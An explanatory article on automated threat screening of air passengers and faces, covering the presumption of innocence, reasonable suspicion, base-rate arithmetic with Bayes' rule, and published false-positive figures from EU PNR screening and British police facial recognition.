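# The presumption of innocence and false positives in automated threat screening

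## What is automated threat screening, and what is the presumption of innocence?

Automated threat screening uses computers to check many people's data and pick out those who may be dangerous. Border agencies screen air passengers this way before they land, and some police forces screen the faces of people who walk past a camera. An alert means that a person deserves a closer look, and the computer issues it before any human has reviewed the case. Nearly everyone screened is harmless, but some harmless people still set off alerts.

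The presumption of innocence is a rule from criminal law that a person counts as innocent until proved guilty according to law. Lawyers dispute how far it applies beyond the trial. Screening happens long before any trial, and most of the people screened will never face one.

### One passenger, stage by stage

Elena Marković, an invented passenger, is a Serbian dentist who poses no threat to anyone and books a flight from Belgrade to Vienna. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or PNR Directive, sets the rules for screening her booking. Passenger name records (PNR) are the booking details that airlines pass to authorities.

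The airline stores Elena's name, itinerary, contact details and means of payment for its own business. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* traces how authorities later began using such commercial records for automated screening. The airline sends her record to Austria's passenger information unit, the office that processes PNR data there. The unit must immediately delete any data that is not on the directive's permitted list.

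Next, the unit's software compares her record with other databases, including those on people the police are seeking. One file concerns a "Jelena Markovic". Deciding whether the two records describe the same woman takes judgement, which the software's designers have turned into a formula. A formula that accepts only identical spellings can miss a real suspect because a clerk typed one letter differently, while one that accepts near matches returns more namesakes.

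Suppose Elena's surname and year of birth match those of a wanted person, and their first names are nearly identical. The software counts the matches or converts them into a score, and issues an alert if the result is above a threshold. Officials chose that threshold before Elena bought her ticket. A lower one would catch more wanted people, but it would also flag more people who merely have similar names. Elena's result is above the threshold, so the system issues an alert.

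An officer must now review the case, because the directive requires individual review "by non-automated means" of every positive match. The unit may pass data to the police or another competent authority only case by case. If the police file holds a full date of birth, the officer may see that it differs from Elena's and drop the matter, and she will never hear of it. If the file holds only a year of birth, the officer may be unable to tell the women apart and may forward the alert.

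In Vienna, border police take Elena aside and question her for an hour. Consequences elsewhere can be heavier. People on the US terrorist watchlist, a government list of known or suspected threats, may face extra airport checks or a ban on flying. The border police establish that Elena is the wrong woman and let her go, but the same booking details will produce the same alert on her next trip unless somebody records that finding where the software will use it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the tools US agencies have for this. Customs officers can create an override record so that colleagues do not pull the same traveller aside again, and the airport security agency keeps a Cleared List of people it has previously confused with someone on the watchlist.

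### Four ways of producing an alert

Elena's alert came from list matching, in which software searches for people an agency has already named. The method depends on the quality of the list and its identifiers, and it cannot find a dangerous person no agency has heard of.

Fixed rules can flag passengers whether or not the police already know them. The PNR Directive allows units to check bookings against "pre-determined criteria", which are combinations of features that officials write down in advance. A hypothetical example is a one-way ticket on a particular route, bought in cash on the day of departure. Every passenger who fits the criteria triggers an alert. The criteria must be targeted, proportionate and specific, and may never be based on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Units must review them regularly and may analyse PNR data to write new ones.

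A learned risk score comes from a machine-learning program rather than a rule written by a person. The program finds features in past data that tended to occur together with the outcome of interest, and uses them to score new people. The legal scholar Francesca Galli writes in *Law Enforcement and Data-Driven Predictions at the National and EU Level* that these correlations are closer to suspicion than to evidence. Learned scores are also harder to question than fixed rules. An officer can read a fixed rule and see which features of a booking met it, but Galli observes that police and judges can at times hardly follow the calculation behind a learned prediction.

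Face matching compares images instead of names. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the steps in a 2026 briefing. Software locates a face in a picture, converts its features into a numerical template and computes how similar that template is to others in a database. Scores run from 0 to 1, and some live police systems ignore scores below 0.6. When a score is above that threshold, the system notifies officers near the camera, who decide what to do. Like name matching, face matching cannot identify people who are not on the list. The lists that UK police use with live cameras cover people wanted by the police or courts, a much wider group than terrorist suspects.

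The PNR Directive permits both database comparison and pre-determined criteria, so one booking can be screened both ways. Elena could have matched no entry on the lists and still matched a rule.

### Why the data are uncertain

Names are a poor identifier. Clerks misspell them, and a name written in Cyrillic or Arabic has several reasonable spellings in Latin letters. Two people may also share a name and a date of birth.

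Some intelligence goes out of date, and some was never true. A report that someone associates with a terrorist suspect may be true when an agency files it but outdated a few years later because the two have broken off contact. GAO also describes cases in which an innocent traveller's identifiers end up in a suspect's record by mistake. Software that compares the data more precisely will then flag that innocent traveller more reliably.

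Fields are also often empty. Airlines design their booking forms to sell tickets, and the PNR Directive does not require them to collect anything more, according to its recitals as reproduced by EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation. Some airlines keep passport details with the booking and others do not. A date of birth that would have cleared Elena in seconds may therefore be missing from her booking record as well as from the police file.

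Finally, linked databases combine sources that differ in reliability. A fingerprint from an arrest and a tip from an informant can sit in the same file. Galli warns that joining police records to company data could greatly increase errors, because companies collect data under weaker procedural safeguards. Police records also overrepresent any neighbourhood or ethnic group that officers have concentrated on, and a program that learns from these records may reproduce the imbalance. Old or low-resolution custody photographs and poor CCTV footage make face matching less reliable.

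### Three errors that are easy to confuse

The only error in Elena's case was mistaking her for Jelena Markovic. The police file may have been entirely right about Markovic. A further identifier, such as a full date of birth or a fingerprint, would correct the mistake.

In a wrongful listing, the file really does concern Elena, but she is innocent. Perhaps an informant confused her with a cousin, or the original suspicion was reasonable but no longer holds, and nobody has deleted the entry. The software works as designed, and the officer correctly confirms that she is the woman on the list. Better identity checks would not help her, because only a fresh look at the evidence behind the entry can. Official language does not always distinguish the two problems. GAO at one point uses "misidentified" both for people who resemble someone on the watchlist and for people who have stayed on it too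 long, although it goes on to explain them separately.

In a third version, there is no file. Elena pays cash for a one-way ticket to Vienna on the day of travel because her mother has fallen ill there. She is harmless, but she meets the invented rule described above. Every item in her record is true, so she has nothing to correct. An officer can clear her after a closer look, and officials can rewrite the rule if it catches too many people like her. EU legislators foresaw this problem, and the directive's recitals call for criteria that keep to a minimum "the number of innocent people wrongly identified".

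### Measuring the errors

In all three versions, Elena is a false positive, meaning that the system flagged her although she is not a threat. Whether she still counts as one after human review depends on what the officer does. A false negative is a dangerous person whom the system did not flag. The invented counts below, from before any officer reviews the alerts, show how the usual measures relate to one another.

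| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent people | 192 | 99,798 | 99,990 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of real threats in the population screened, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. There are 192 false positives and 2 false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people screened who are flagged, here 192 of 99,990, or about 0.19%. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are threats, here 8 of 200, or 4%. An official could say that the system flags only about one innocent person in 520, a critic could reply that 24 of every 25 alerts concern innocent people, and both would be right. Bayes' rule, a formula in probability theory, uses the base rate to connect the two figures.

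If human reviewers cleared 150 of the 192 innocent people and none of the 8 threats, 42 false positives would remain and precision would rise to 16%. An error figure is therefore of little use to readers unless they know at which of these points the errors were counted.

Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. According to POST, live face matching by London's Metropolitan Police produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. That is a precision of 99.5% for the alerts, before officers decided how to respond, and POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. An alert counted as true if the face belonged to the person on the list, so these figures measure mistaken identity but not whether people were wrongly listed. The number of alerts also doesn't show how many wanted people passed the camera without triggering one.

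### The presumption of innocence in the treaties

Three human rights texts state the presumption in nearly the same words. Article 14(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, gives everyone "charged with a criminal offence" the right "to be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". Under Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, everyone so charged "shall be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". Article 48(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats that guarantee for "everyone who has been charged". The Charter's official explanations, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency publishes in *Article 48*, give the Charter right the same meaning and scope as the Convention right. The explanations do not have the force of law, but they guide the Charter's interpretation.

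Under *General Comment No. 32* (2007), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 14, the prosecution must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused has the benefit of any doubt. All public authorities must refrain from prejudging the outcome of a trial, for instance by publicly affirming that the accused is guilty. The committee allows no departure from the presumption even in a public emergency, which matters in threat screening because governments often invoke emergencies there. It does not treat every burden before conviction as a breach, and a court may refuse bail, for example, without affecting the presumption.

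All three texts protect people who have been "charged". That word covers more than a formal indictment, and the handbook *Right to a Fair Trial* (2021) includes the pre-trial investigation of an accused person. But Article 6(2) does not normally apply to measures against a person who faces no criminal charge, according to *Article 6 (criminal limb) Presumption of innocence*, a case-law summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. The court also distinguishes between officials who voice a suspicion, which it has accepted in various situations, and officials who declare someone guilty. Nobody has charged Elena, and the border police never called her guilty.

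### Reasonable suspicion

A different standard, reasonable suspicion, governs much of what the police may do before a charge. It requires specific facts that point to a particular person, and it is easier to meet than proof. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and to frisk a person they reasonably believe to be armed.

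In Europe, the leading terrorism case is *Case of Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Police in Northern Ireland arrested three people in 1986 as suspected terrorists, held two of them for about 44 hours and the third for about 30, and released them all without charge. The law at the time required only that the arresting officer honestly suspect the person. The court also required facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. It accepted that police must act quickly against terrorism, often using secret sources that the government need not disclose, but it still required the government to produce some facts. Fox and Campbell had convictions for explosives offences from 1979, which the court held could reinforce a suspicion but could not be the only basis for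 an arrest some seven years later.

The judges split four to three. The dissenters thought that a genuine suspicion about specific acts must have rested on some information, and that in such cases there is no sharp distinction between genuine and reasonable suspicion. The same disagreement applies to alerts, which also give an officer a conclusion whose grounds may be secret or hard to reconstruct.

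An alert may be backed by less evidence than reasonable suspicion requires, or by none. A correct match to a person on a watchlist is backed by the evidence used to list them, but that evidence can be weak. GAO describes a category of the US watchlist for people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist. A passenger who fits a rule or receives a high score may only resemble other people, with no fact tying them to an offence. Galli argues that reasonable suspicion traditionally could not rest on generalisations about categories of people, and that data-driven screening weakens this limit because it starts with everyone's data and then looks for suspects.

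Elena has therefore lost an hour and may now be recorded in a database, although no one has charged her and possibly no one had reasonable grounds to suspect her. The treaties set out plainly what the state owes a person it accuses, which leaves the question of what it owes a person it has flagged but not accused.

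## Why do accurate systems flag mostly innocent people?

The number of true alerts cannot exceed the number of dangerous people in the population. When innocent people outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, even a tiny error rate among the innocent produces far more false positives than that. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the share of alerts that are false. The false positives counted below are alerts that no officer has yet reviewed, until the discussion turns to second checks.

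### Bayes' rule applied to 500 million journeys

A hypothetical system screens 500 million passenger journeys a year. Real targets make 500 of these journeys, so the base rate is one in a million. The system detects 90% of the targets and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore issues 450 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones (0.1% of the 499,999,500 innocent journeys). Its precision is 450 divided by 500,450, or about 0.09%, so roughly one alert in 1,100 concerns a real target.

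Bayes' rule reaches the same answer from rates instead of counts:

> precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × innocent share)

Here the detection term is 0.9 × 0.000001 and the false positive term is 0.001 × 0.999999, which is more than a thousand times larger. Improving detection would barely raise precision, since even a system that caught all 500 targets would have a precision of only 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would help much more, raising precision to about 0.9%. For half the alerts to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 9 in 10 million, close to the base rate.

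A system's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the people it flags are innocent. The hypothetical system classifies 99.9% of journeys correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9999% accurate, because its only mistakes would be the 500 journeys a year it should have flagged.

Bayes' rule also has a version for odds, which is easier to use when evidence accumulates. Before the alert, the odds that a journey is a target's are about 1 to 1,000,000. The alert is 900 times as likely for a target as for an innocent traveller (90% against 0.1%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 900 to 1,000,000, or about 1 to 1,100. An officer who hears that only one innocent passenger in a thousand triggers the alert might conclude that a flagged passenger is 99.9% certain to be dangerous. That conclusion ignores the starting odds, a mistake known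 as the prosecutor's fallacy.

A search can still be reliable when the base rate is low if the evidence is strong enough. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025) contrasts mass screening with DNA databases. Standard DNA profiles match by coincidence about once in a trillion comparisons, so a search through a million innocent people's profiles should almost never produce a chance match, laboratory mistakes aside. The likelihood ratio for a DNA match is large enough to outweigh the low starting odds, whereas travel bookings and behaviour provide far weaker evidence.

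Two published calculations use different assumptions, and both find that most flagged people would be innocent. An article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, examines a programme in which airport staff looked for signs of deception in brief interviews. It assumes 50 terrorists in a decade of US domestic flights, 99% detection and a 1% false positive rate, and finds that a flagged passenger has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of being a terrorist. *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), from the European digital rights network EDRi, imagines a city of one million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a system that misses 1% of terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people. The article overstates its case in saying that the problem "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy". A false positive rate of 0.001%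 in the same city would produce about 10 false alerts alongside the 99 true ones, although a system that accurate would be difficult to build.

### The figure of 500,000 for EU air travel

A figure similar to the one in the invented example circulates about the EU's real system. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025) write that PNR screening should produce 500,000 false positives a year within the EU, assuming 99.9% accuracy. This is a projection, calculated by multiplying a number of passengers by an assumed error rate. One of the two works the paper cites for the figure, the EDRi article, does not contain it.

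The projection's passenger volume is plausible. Wernick and colleagues quote Eurostat's count of 198 million air passengers in the EU in the first three months of 2024, about half of them on flights to or from countries outside it. At that pace, flights into and out of the EU carry about 400 million passengers a year. The assumed error rate is less well supported. At 0.01% the projection would shrink to 50,000, and at 1% it would grow to 5 million. The human rights lawyer Douwe Korff (2021) estimates more loosely that matching against profiles wrongly labels "tens, perhaps hundreds of thousands" of innocent travellers. Neither estimate can replace counts of actual alerts, which some national units have released.

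Some of the disagreement is about what "false positive rate" means. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula argue that looking for a few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers can make extremely high false positive rates "a mathematical near-certainty". Strictly, that rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, and it can be as low as 0.1% in such a search. But because offenders are so rare, most alerts will almost certainly be false.

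### When several sources agree

An agency might hope to overcome the low base rate by combining sources. Suppose the odds that a particular traveller is a threat are 1 to 100,000, and the software then finds three indicators, each 20 times as common among threats as among innocent people. If the indicators are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. The odds become 8,000 to 100,000, a probability of about 7%, which may well justify a closer look.

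If all three indicators reflect the same fact, the odds should be multiplied by 20 only once, giving 20 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.02%. Counting that fact three times makes the risk look several hundred times higher than it is.

This double counting can easily happen in linked databases. Say an informant tells the police that a man has met a recruiter for a terrorist group. The police record the tip, an intelligence service copies the record, and a foreign partner copies it again. Software that searches all three databases finds three entries, which an analyst may mistake for confirmation of the tip. But the copies would exist whether the informant was right or wrong. Once the analyst knows about the police entry, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the copies give no further reason to suspect the man.

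Indicators can overlap without any copying. Elena's one-way ticket, cash payment and same-day booking all resulted from one family emergency, which a program counts three times if it scores the features separately. Each feature should count only for the evidence it adds to the others. If the one-way ticket multiplies the odds by 20, but the cash payment and late booking then multiply them by only 3 each, the total factor is 180. The probability is then about 0.18%, a fortieth of what it would be if the features were independent.

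When real cases are very rare, "the vast majority of all positive cases will be false positives", according to a discussion of data mining hosted by EFF, the US digital rights group. The discussion also suggests that data about relationships between people may help to show that a flag was mistaken.

### Fifteen coincidences out of a thousand

Pollanen mainly studies a system that collects many facts about each person and issues an alert when enough of them match something suspicious. In the central example, the system monitors 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person has been at a place of interest to the police. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute by coincidence, and anyone with at least 15 matches triggers an alert.

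The rule flags a person who matches any 15 of 1,000 attributes. An innocent person has only about a 3 in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance, but there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose 15 from 1,000. Pollanen calculates that a city of one million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts.

The calculation starts from the average. With 1,000 attributes and a 0.5% chance of matching each, an innocent person has five chance matches on average, so the threshold of 15 is only three times the ordinary number. When there are many attributes and each rarely matches, the number of matches per person closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If λ is the average, the probability of exactly j matches is

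> e<sup>−λ</sup> × λ<sup>j</sup> ÷ j!

where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. With λ = 5, about 157 people in a million have exactly 15 matches, 49 have 16, 14 have 17, and five or six have more. Together they make up the 226.

The exact binomial formula gives about 216 false alerts per million, so the Poisson approximation is only about 5% too high. Pollanen puts the approximation's overall error at about 0.001, but that figure alone would not show that it is accurate here, because the probability being estimated is smaller, about 0.0002.

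### What correlation does to the count

The figure of 226 assumes that one chance match doesn't make another more likely, but real data violate this assumption. A woman whose bus passes a monitored building will match that location every working day, and all those matches have the same cause. Pollanen estimates that if people's routines persist for about 30 days, a year of daily location records carries about as much information as six independent observations. Correlation leaves the average number of matches unchanged, but more people have no matches and more have a great many.

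In an extreme case, the attributes come in 67 blocks of 15, and all the attributes in a block match together or not at all. People still average about five matches, but one coincidence is now enough to reach the threshold because the scoring rule counts it 15 times. An innocent person has about a 28.5% chance of matching at least one block, which means some 285,000 false alerts per million people instead of 226.

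Pollanen found a milder effect in a test on real data. The test applied 15 indicators, such as self-employment and a graduate degree, to US census records of 30,162 people, all assumed to be innocent. At thresholds from four to seven matches, the rule flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the Poisson formula predicts. Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system, so the test is an illustration, and he describes the paper's treatment of correlation as heuristic.

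### Why more heavily watched groups set off more alerts

Police attention generates records, so people in a heavily policed neighbourhood live near more places of interest and match more attributes in ordinary life. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, both screened on 100 attributes with a threshold of three matches. Residents of the lightly surveilled neighbourhood match each attribute with a probability of 0.5%, and the system produces about 1,400 false alerts. In the heavily surveilled neighbourhood, the probability is 2% and the system produces about 32,300. The probability is four times higher, but there are 23 times as many false alerts, because the threshold is well above the average number of matches and a small rise in that average moves many more people past it.

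The census test showed the same pattern. Asian and Pacific Islander men made up 2% of the people but 5% of the alerts at a threshold of five and 17% at a threshold of eight. This happened because the indicators, which included high income and foreign birth, applied to them more often than to other groups, not because anyone had watched them more closely.

Raising the threshold from three matches to six in both neighbourhoods cuts the expected number of false alerts by 95%, to about 1,660 in the heavily watched neighbourhood and one or two in the other, but widens the ratio between them to more than a thousand to one. Pollanen concludes that threshold changes cannot remove the disparity, and the figures support this for a single common threshold. Separate thresholds could nearly remove it. Requiring three matches in the lightly watched neighbourhood and six in the heavily watched one would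 flag 1.4% and 1.7% of innocent residents, respectively. Pollanen acknowledges this option but objects that it builds the unequal surveillance into the rule, and argues that only equal data collection would solve the problem.

Wernick and colleagues note that debiasing a passenger screening system would not remove its false positives. The base rate would stay the same. In the example of 500 million journeys, debiasing could spread the 500,000 false alerts more evenly among groups, but it would not reduce the total.

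### Can a higher threshold solve the problem?

The formulas in Pollanen's paper do not support its abstract's broader claim that, beyond a critical scale, "failure cannot be prevented through threshold adjustment or algorithmic refinement". In the example with 1,000 attributes, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts the expected number of false alerts per million innocent people from 226 to about 0.35. Raising it to 25 cuts the number to about 0.00016, which is less than one false alert in 500 million journeys.

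The claim comes from a scenario where data accumulate but the threshold stays fixed. Pollanen describes a border system that begins with 100 attributes, a 1% chance of matching each, and a threshold of five. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller has five matches after about four years, enough to be flagged. An agency that raised its threshold as its data grew would avoid this. If matches are independent, the Poisson formula shows that doubling the attributes from 1,000 to 2,000 and the threshold from 15 to 30 reduces false alerts from 226 per million to about 0.25 per million.

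A system with a higher threshold misses more targets. Pollanen sketches a formula for how detection might decline as the threshold rises, and acknowledges that precision would eventually approach 100%. The paper goes no further because a full answer requires knowing how many attributes real targets match, which varies by application. As an invented example, suppose that real targets match 20 attributes on average, that their matches also follow a Poisson distribution, and that the system screens the same 500 million journeys with 500 targets among them.

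| Threshold | False positives before review | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 matches | about 113,000 | 448 | 52 | 0.4% |
| 20 matches | about 170 | 265 | 235 | 61% |
| 25 matches | fewer than 1 | 78 | 422 | 99.9% |

At the highest threshold, almost every alert is correct, but the system fails to flag five out of six targets. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the formulas do not include.

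The table also probably makes screening look more accurate than it would be in practice. It assumes that matches are independent, but correlation increases false alerts most at high thresholds. In the extreme case with blocks of 15 attributes, raising the threshold to 25 would still leave about 45,000 false alerts per million innocent people. The table also assumes that targets match more attributes than innocent people do. If a careful attacker matches no more than anyone else, no threshold will separate the two. A narrower version of Pollanen's claim still holds: where data are strongly correlated or targets look like everyone else, an agency may find no threshold that gives it both few false alerts and few missed targets.

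### The case for screening in stages

Supporters of data mining reply that the base-rate objection applies to a system in which a single alert decides guilt, and that nobody should build such a system. Kim Taipale (2007) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that many critics who cite false positives "fundamentally misunderstand data mining and how it can be used in counterterrorism applications".

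In a 2012 blog post, *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted an essay on a US project to detect hostile intent at airports. According to the essay, if one person in a million is a terrorist, a system that is right 99.99% of the time would falsely accuse 99 people for every terrorist it found. A reader of the blog replied that the proper comparison is with having no information at all. By that standard the invented airline system does well, because its precision of 0.09% is 900 times the base rate. Those odds don't justify an arrest, but they are a reasonable guide to whom to look at again. At ten minutes per alert, checking the system's output takes about 83,000 hours a year, compared with 83 million hours to check every journey by hand.

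Suppose a document check follows each alert, clearing 99% of the innocent people flagged and recognising 90% of the real targets. After the check, 405 of the 450 targets and 5,000 of the 500,000 innocent travellers are still flagged. Precision is now 405 out of 5,405, or 7.5%, more than 80 times what it was. However, the number of missed targets rises from 50 to 95, because each extra stage is another chance to miss one.

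This gain depends on the document check's errors being independent of the computer's. Elena's passport gives her full date of birth, which the computer did not have. An officer who only looks up her name in another copy of the same watchlist will get the same match again. If every innocent person flagged by the computer also failed the later check, precision would stay below 0.09%. Even partial overlap removes most of the gain. If one in five of the flagged innocent travellers fails again for the reason that triggered the alert, and the document check clears 99% of the rest, about 104,000 false positives remain and precision is 0.4% instead of 7.5%.

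The Cato Institute article opposes mass behaviour screening but accepts layered security on the same condition of independence. It recommends narrowing the population first, as a detective lists suspects before questioning anyone. Doctors call this raising the pre-test probability. If intelligence picked out one million of the 500 million journeys, and half of the 500 targets were among them, the base rate would rise to 1 in 4,000. The original system, with the same error rates, would then flag 225 targets and about 1,000 innocent people, a precision of 18%. The other 250 targets would never be screened, so the method depends on good intelligence. The article gives the example of the man who tried to blow up an airliner in 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. His father had already reported him to the CIA, yet he boarded without a targeted search.

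Repeated observation can also raise precision. In *Can Total Information Awareness work*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) defended a US plan to mine large data collections for signs of terrorism, comparing the task to telling biased coins from fair ones. One toss reveals little about a coin, but enough tosses will reveal a bias. If the same traveller triggers the airline system on two journeys, and the errors are independent, the odds that the traveller is a target are multiplied by 900 × 900, and the probability reaches about 45%.

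Elena's alerts are not independent, though, because her name resembles the same entry every time, so a second alert provides almost no new evidence. Some attackers may also travel only once, so they would never produce a second alert. If a single alert is enough for questioning, repeated screening can even increase the chance that an innocent person is questioned. With a 0.1% false positive rate and independent errors, an innocent person who flies 20 times a year has a 2% chance of at least one alert.

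Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, offered a more technical defence in *Information Awareness*. They argued that most technical critiques made simplistic assumptions about the data, the classifiers and how such systems fit together. They built a simulation meant to be more realistic and, in Jensen's summary, showed that both the accuracy and the privacy impact of a hypothetical system "could be substantially improved". Although a simulation can establish that better designs exist, it cannot show that an agency's real data behave like the simulated data.

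Answering questions after the hearing at which Taipale spoke, Jim Harper (2007) said the burden of proof lies with those who want to use data mining to find terrorists. For screening in stages, they would have to show how often innocent people flagged by the computer also fail the later checks, a rate that has to be assumed in simulations.

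## How often do deployed systems flag the wrong person, and does human review catch it?

Few agencies publish how many computer alerts their officers reject. Some of the fullest figures come from EU passenger screening and British police face matching. Officers reject more than four in five alerts about EU air passengers, while London's live cameras pick the wrong face in about one alert in 200. These rates are not directly comparable because the two systems are used to find different people and errors are defined differently in each.

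### Air passengers in the EU

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the PNR Directive while acknowledging that at least five out of six people flagged by automated screening had turned out to be false positives on individual review. The figure covers 2018 and 2019 and comes from the working document behind the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, although EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) attributes it to a Commission impact assessment.

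The Commission also reported that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the national units had collected. After review, the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities. For every million passengers, that makes 5,900 alerts, of which officers dismissed 4,800, or about 81%, and forwarded 1,100.

The widely repeated projection of 500,000 false positives a year was based on an assumed rate of one innocent passenger flagged in every thousand. Based on the Commission's figures, the rate seems to be nearly five in a thousand. At that rate, the roughly 400 million people who fly into or out of the EU each year would generate about 1.9 million dismissed alerts. This estimate is rough, because some national units were still building their systems in 2019 and may have changed their rules since.

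A forwarded alert means that an officer thought the match was worth another authority's attention, not that the passenger proved dangerous. The officer may have confirmed that the traveller is the person in a police file, but the file itself may be wrong. If the alert came from a rule, the officer may have found no innocent explanation for the pattern in the booking. The directive also covers serious crime such as drug trafficking, so many of the 1,100 would not have been terrorist suspects even if every suspicion was right. The Commission's shares do not show how many of these passengers the police later arrested or cleared. If no dismissed passenger was a real threat, the precision of the original alerts was at most about 19%, and probably lower.

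National results can be far worse than the EU average. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in April 2019 that German software had produced 94,098 matches in its first seven months, of which officers had confirmed 277. Even if all 277 were real threats, the software's precision before review was only 0.3%. A gap that large between countries probably reflects differences in how they match names and which databases they search, since the share of passengers who pose a threat is unlikely to vary that much.

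An error rate above 80% does not by itself show that the analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime, although EDRi calls it ample evidence. A filter is somewhat useful if it narrows a million passengers to 5,900 and an officer considers about a fifth of those worth following up. Whether it justifies the intrusion depends on what the forwarded cases led to and what happened to everybody else. EDRi's stronger objection is that the court relied on manual review to correct the software's mistakes without considering that reviewers may be inclined to agree with the software.

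### Searching custody photographs

Besides running live cameras, British police search for faces retrospectively. An officer compares an image from a past incident, such as a CCTV still, with photographs of people the police have detained.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm that all police forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results says the database holds about 19 million custody images and police run around 25,000 of these searches a month. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the test gallery.

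The test also measured what happens when the person is absent from the gallery, so that any face the software returns must belong to somebody else. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one face. It counts errors before any human looks at the results. At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory found large differences between groups:

| Person in the searched image | Searches returning a wrong face |
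|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

About one in ten searches using a Black woman's image returned a stranger when she was not in the gallery, nearly 250 times the rate for white people. POST describes the figure for Black women as a percentage "of false positive identifications", which could be misread to mean that Black women account for a tenth of all errors.

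The Home Office's summary gives none of these group rates and mentions a higher risk for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The police and crime commissioners' association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards, and that the absence of known harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". POST links the same kind of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only a week before it commented. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

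According to a *Guardian* report of December 2025, police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in 2024, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The fall does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. To find out, a force would have had to follow up the extra matches returned at the lower threshold and record which ones led to the right person.

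A November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that, before review, the software returned at least one possible match in 74% of them. These figures are cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software.

The share of searches that concern people already in the database is surprisingly high if the laboratory's error rates also hold in real searches. At the worst rate in the table, the software returns a wrong face in 9.9% of searches for people who are not in the database. If it also finds 99% of the people who are, about 72% of searches would have to concern somebody police had already photographed in custody for 74% of all searches to return something. This is possible, since many offenders have been arrested before.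 The alternative is that blurred images and a database of 19 million photographs produce many more wrong faces than the test did.

By contrast, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead. If this counts only the leads that remained after an operator examined the results, operators may be discarding nearly everything the software suggests. But Scottish police may also be using different settings or poorer images, so the difference between the two figures would not measure the effect of review.

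The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The laboratory tested it too, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. This suggests that face matching can avoid large group differences. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, but according to CaraComp, the inspectors still found in their report that November that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

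### Live cameras

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, counted before officers decided what to do. The published false positive rate of 0.0003% implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were Black, according to the force's annual report, though ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias.

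According to POST, the 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests, so fewer than half of the correct matches ended with someone in custody. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of those arrested and the force wanted 347.

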